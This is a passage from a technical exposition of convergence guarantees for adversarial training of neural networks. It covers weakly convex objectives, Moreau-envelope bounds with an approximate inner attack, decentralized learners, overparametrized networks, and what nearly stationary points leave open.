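For deep networks with smooth activations, a weaker assumption than convexity may be reasonable. If ∇_θ ℓ changes by at most L times the distance that θ moves, then ℓ can fall below its tangent, but only by a limited amount:

ℓ(θ′,δ) ≥ ℓ(θ,δ) + ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ)·(θ′ − θ) − (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Repeating the convex argument with this inequality gives, for the gradient g at an η-approximate maximiser,

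f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) − η + g·(θ′ − θ) − (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

So f, like the objective of Fiez and colleagues, is weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex if we add (L/2)‖θ‖². Weak convexity permits upward kinks like the one in |θ|, but not downward kinks like that in −|θ|. ReLU units can produce downward kinks, as in the earlier saw-tooth example, so this analysis does not cover them.

Without convexity, a proof cannot promise that the loss approaches its minimum. It can only promise that training approaches a stationary point, where zero is a subgradient. To measure this, we can again use the Moreau envelope, this time for f itself:

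e(θ) = the minimum over θ′ of f(θ′) + L‖θ′ − θ‖².

The quadratic term makes this problem strongly convex in θ′, so it has a unique minimiser θ̂. As before, the gradient ∇e(θ) = 2L(θ − θ̂) is small only if θ is close to a nearly stationary point of f. For f(θ) = |θ| and L = 1, the envelope is θ² for θ between −½ and ½. Its gradient there is 2θ, which shrinks to zero at the minimum even though the slope of |θ| does not.

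To see how a training step changes the envelope, write r for the distance from θₜ to θ̂, the minimiser that belongs to θₜ. Since θ̂ is one candidate in the minimum that defines e(θₜ₊₁),

e(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θ̂) + L‖θ̂ − θₜ + αg‖² ≤ e(θₜ) + 2αL g·(θ̂ − θₜ) + α²LG².

Setting θ′ = θ̂ in the inequality for g gives

g·(θ̂ − θₜ) ≤ f(θ̂) − f(θₜ) + η + Lr²/2.

Strong convexity of the problem that defines θ̂ gives f(θₜ) ≥ f(θ̂) + 3Lr²/2. Together these imply that g·(θ̂ − θₜ) ≤ η − Lr². Since ‖∇e(θₜ)‖ = 2Lr,

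e(θₜ₊₁) ≤ e(θₜ) − (α/2)‖∇e(θₜ)‖² + 2αLη + α²LG².

Now let Δ be the amount by which e initially exceeds its minimum. Adding over T steps and dividing by αT/2 gives

the average of ‖∇e(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + 2αLG² + 4Lη.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019) developed this kind of argument for weakly convex functions in general, and Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) applied it to min-max problems with an approximate inner search.

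With the best step size, the two terms that involve α add up to 4G√(LΔ/T). Reducing this sum to ν² takes 16ΔLG²/ν⁴ steps, which has the same form as the bound Fiez and colleagues prove. They differentiate through the attack, so their smoothness constant can grow exponentially with the number of attack steps. Here L depends only on the loss with δ held fixed, but the full bound never falls below 4Lη, however large T is.

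### Why the attack can be random

The step just analysed uses g in the product g·(θ̂ − θₜ), which is linear in g, and in ‖g‖², which is at most G². The point θ̂ depends on θₜ but not on the perturbation the attack returns. So if the attack is random, the expected value of the product is ĝ(θₜ)·(θ̂ − θₜ), where ĝ is the proxy gradient. Taking expectations of the inequality for g gives the same inequality for ĝ, with η replaced by the average gap. The rest of the proof holds unchanged, as does the convex proof.

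An algorithm therefore does not have to compute ĝ, because a single random attack per input is enough. This holds even though the gradient at that attack may be far from ĝ, and both vectors may be far from every subgradient of f at θₜ. In the earlier example, where two equally likely perturbations gave ĝ = 0 instead of 1, the average gap was only 0.01, so the mistake adds little to the bound in the proof.

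The proof allows f and its envelope to rise in some steps, with the envelope rising by up to 2αLη + α²LG² in each. In the example with gradients a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), a step from the tie along either −a or −b raises f, but the α²LG² term covers these increases. The proof requires only that steps along −g point towards θ̂ on average, apart from the error η.

Because η is also an average over inputs, the bound may hardly change if the attack fails completely on a few images, but it then offers no protection for those images.

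### How high the floors are

The table compares the floors for small steps and many iterations. The strongly concave floor uses the loss gap instead of FOSC, and this gap bounds the squared gradient error by 2M²η/μ.

| Assumption on ℓ | Can worst perturbations tie? | What the bound measures | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave in δ, smooth in both variables | No | Mean of ‖∇f‖² | 2M²η/μ |
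| Convex in θ | Yes | Excess worst-case loss | η |
| Smooth in θ | Yes | Mean of ‖∇e‖² | 4Lη |

Without strong concavity, the floor is 4Lη, which does not depend on μ and so does not grow as μ tends to 0. However, the result then describes a point near θ rather than the gradient of f at θ, which may not exist.

With a floor of 4Lη, the envelope's gradient has a typical length of 2√(Lη), and the nearly stationary point is typically within √(η/L) of θ.

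| L | η | Length of the envelope's gradient | Distance to θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Halving the floor of the gradient bound requires a gap four times smaller. The bound can also be vacuous. With G = 1, L = 100 and η = 0.01, it is 2, but the norm of the envelope's gradient never exceeds G. Training must also run long enough for the bound to get near its floor. With L = G = Δ = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is still 0.28 after ten thousand steps, compared with a floor of 0.2.

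The floor is exact because a search with gap η can stop training that far from a stationary point. Suppose that near θ = 0 one perturbation has loss −θ²/2 and another has loss 0.01 − 0.1θ − θ²/2. (Both losses can level off further out, so that f has a minimum.) At θ = 0 the losses are 0 and 0.01, so a search with η = 0.01 may return the weaker perturbation. Its gradient there is zero, so θ never changes, even though the true worst-case loss falls as θ increases. With L = 1, the minimiser θ̂ is 0.1, where the two perturbations tie, and the gradient of the envelope at θ = 0 has length 0.2. Both values match the first row of the table.

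### Training spread over several machines

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) applies the envelope argument to a network of learners, each with its own data and its own copy of the parameters. Each learner attacks its own inputs, takes a gradient step, and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. The perturbation radius and the kind of ball can differ between learners.

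They allow losses that are not concave in δ and worst perturbations that are not unique. They prove that the learners' parameters cluster, with a mean squared disagreement of order α². The mean squared gradient of the envelope at the weighted average of the parameters is at most a term proportional to 1/(αT), plus terms of order α and ε², where ε is the largest radius.

The bound has the same form as the one for a single learner, with ε² in place of the gap. The ε² makes sense for a one-step attack that maximises a linear approximation to the loss over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. If moving δ by a distance r changes ∇_δ ℓ by at most Kr, the linear approximation is wrong by at most Kε²/2 anywhere in the ball. An error of that size can occur at both the attack's perturbation and the true maximiser, so η ≤ Kε² and the floor is at most 4LKε².

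However, ordinary training, with no attack, also satisfies a bound with a floor of order ε². The gradient at the unaltered input differs from the one at a worst perturbation by at most Mε. Putting this error into the envelope argument gives g·(θ̂ − θₜ) ≤ Mεr − Lr², which leaves a floor of 4M²ε². The order of the floor therefore doesn't show whether the attack helped. Cao and colleagues are right that a better search makes the error term smaller, but a bound in terms of η expresses this directly. Also, ε² is not always small. In the usual MNIST ball, the Euclidean distance from the original image to a corner is 8.4.

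They also treat losses that are strongly convex in θ, where the squared distance to the best parameters falls by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor of order α + ε. The approximate subgradient inequality gives a sharper result if the gradients are bounded. When ℓ is strongly convex in θ with constant ν, a step satisfies

‖θₜ₊₁ − z‖² ≤ (1 − 2αν)‖θₜ − z‖² + 2αη + α²G²,

so the floor is η/ν + αG²/(2ν), and for the one-step attack η is of order ε² and not ε. For losses that are merely convex, Cao and colleagues state their bound on the loss only for exact and unique worst perturbations. With bounded gradients, the derivation for a single learner needs neither condition.

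In the simulations with neural networks, the connected learners were more robust than both isolated learners and a single centralised model. The convergence theorem does not predict an advantage over centralised training, since it only bounds how close each method gets to a stationary point of the training objective.

### Very wide networks

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* proves a result about the value of the loss for networks that are not convex in their weights. The proof assumes layers wide enough that training can fit the data while moving every weight only slightly. Over such short distances, the network's output is almost linear in its weights, so if the loss is convex in the output, the training problem is close to convex.

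The theorem for deep ReLU networks keeps the weights within a region around their random starting values, whose size depends on a constant R. It trains only the middle layers. For H such layers and a target accuracy ξ, the width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ξ⁷ and at least of order the square of the input dimension. Then, with high probability, after about R²H²/ξ² steps at least one set of weights along the way satisfies

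loss under the training attack ≤ lowest worst-case loss in the region + ξ.

Halving ξ multiplies the required width by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about 65,000, so the theorem does not describe networks of practical size. For a two-layer network with smooth activations, a width of order R⁴/ξ² is enough.

The attack can be any rule for choosing an allowed perturbation, and the bound contains no η. The loss under such an attack may be discontinuous in the weights, so the usual proofs for gradient descent do not apply to it. The paper instead borrows from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss at each step and the proof assumes nothing about who chose it. The same idea works in the convex case. Let δₜ be the perturbation the attack returns at step t. Since δₜ is in S, its loss at the best parameters z is at most f(z), and convexity gives

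g·(θₜ − z) ≥ ℓ(θₜ,δₜ) − f(z).

Summing as before bounds the average of the losses ℓ(θₜ,δₜ) by f(z) + R²/(2αT) + αG²/2, however far δₜ is from maximising the loss. We need the gap η only to bound the true worst-case loss f(θₜ), which exceeds ℓ(θₜ,δₜ) by up to η.

So the theorem guarantees good performance only against the attack used in training. The definition of an attack includes one that leaves every input unchanged, and for that attack the guarantee concerns the loss on ordinary data. The paper lists the extension to other attacks as an open question.

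The paper also proves that a wide enough two-layer network can have a worst-case training loss close to zero if a robust classifier exists in the corresponding infinite-width model. Together with the convergence theorem, this implies that the loss under the training attack also gets close to zero. But the required width can grow exponentially with the input dimension, and the result covers only training data. The paper further proves that robustness needs more capacity than ordinary accuracy. A class of networks needs a VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) of order at least nd to fit every possible labelling of n well-separated points in d dimensions throughout a ball around each point. Fitting the points alone takes order n log n at most.

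### What a nearly stationary point leaves open

For networks of ordinary width, the envelope bound is the relevant one, and a nearly stationary point can have a high worst-case loss. For example, a two-layer network might classify images into ten classes with no bias terms and an activation that is zero at zero. If all its weights are zero, the loss has zero θ-gradient at every perturbation of every image, so the point is exactly stationary. The network gives each class a probability of one tenth, so its worst-case loss is log 10, or about 2.3. Training from random weights would rarely end there, but a bound on the gradient of the envelope doesn't rule it out.

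The proof also takes the gap as given. If the inner problem is not concave, no attack can certify that its own gap is small. Running more attacks can reveal a higher loss, which gives a lower bound on the gap, but it cannot rule out a still higher one. Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* that finding the global solution of a general min-max problem is NP-hard. Researchers therefore often settle for a pair (θ,δ) at which changing either variable alone gives no first-order improvement in that variable's objective.

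Such a pair can be far from a solution of robust training. The one-unit ReLU network meets this condition at θ = 1 and δ = 0, where the earlier attack never moved. The gap there is 1, so the floor in the envelope bound is correspondingly high, and the bound does not imply that training has succeeded.

The bound also requires a full search at every training step. Gradient descent-ascent takes less computation. It moves θ and δ by one gradient step each and carries δ over to the next round. Razaviyayn and colleagues show that this method moves away from the solution even for the product θδ, when both variables are unconstrained. With simultaneous steps of size α, each round multiplies θ² + δ² by 1 + α². Projecting δ onto a bounded set stops it from growing without limit, but the carried-over δ may still have a large gap, and the envelope bound would then be uninformative.

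To bound η from above, one needs an upper limit on the loss over all of S, which neural network verification algorithms can compute. Subtracting the loss that an attack found from this limit gives a guaranteed bound on η. For example, if the upper limit is 0.50 and the attack loss is 0.46, η is at most 0.04, so for L = 1 the envelope's gradient would have a floor of 0.4. If the upper limit is loose, the attack may be much better than this calculation suggests.
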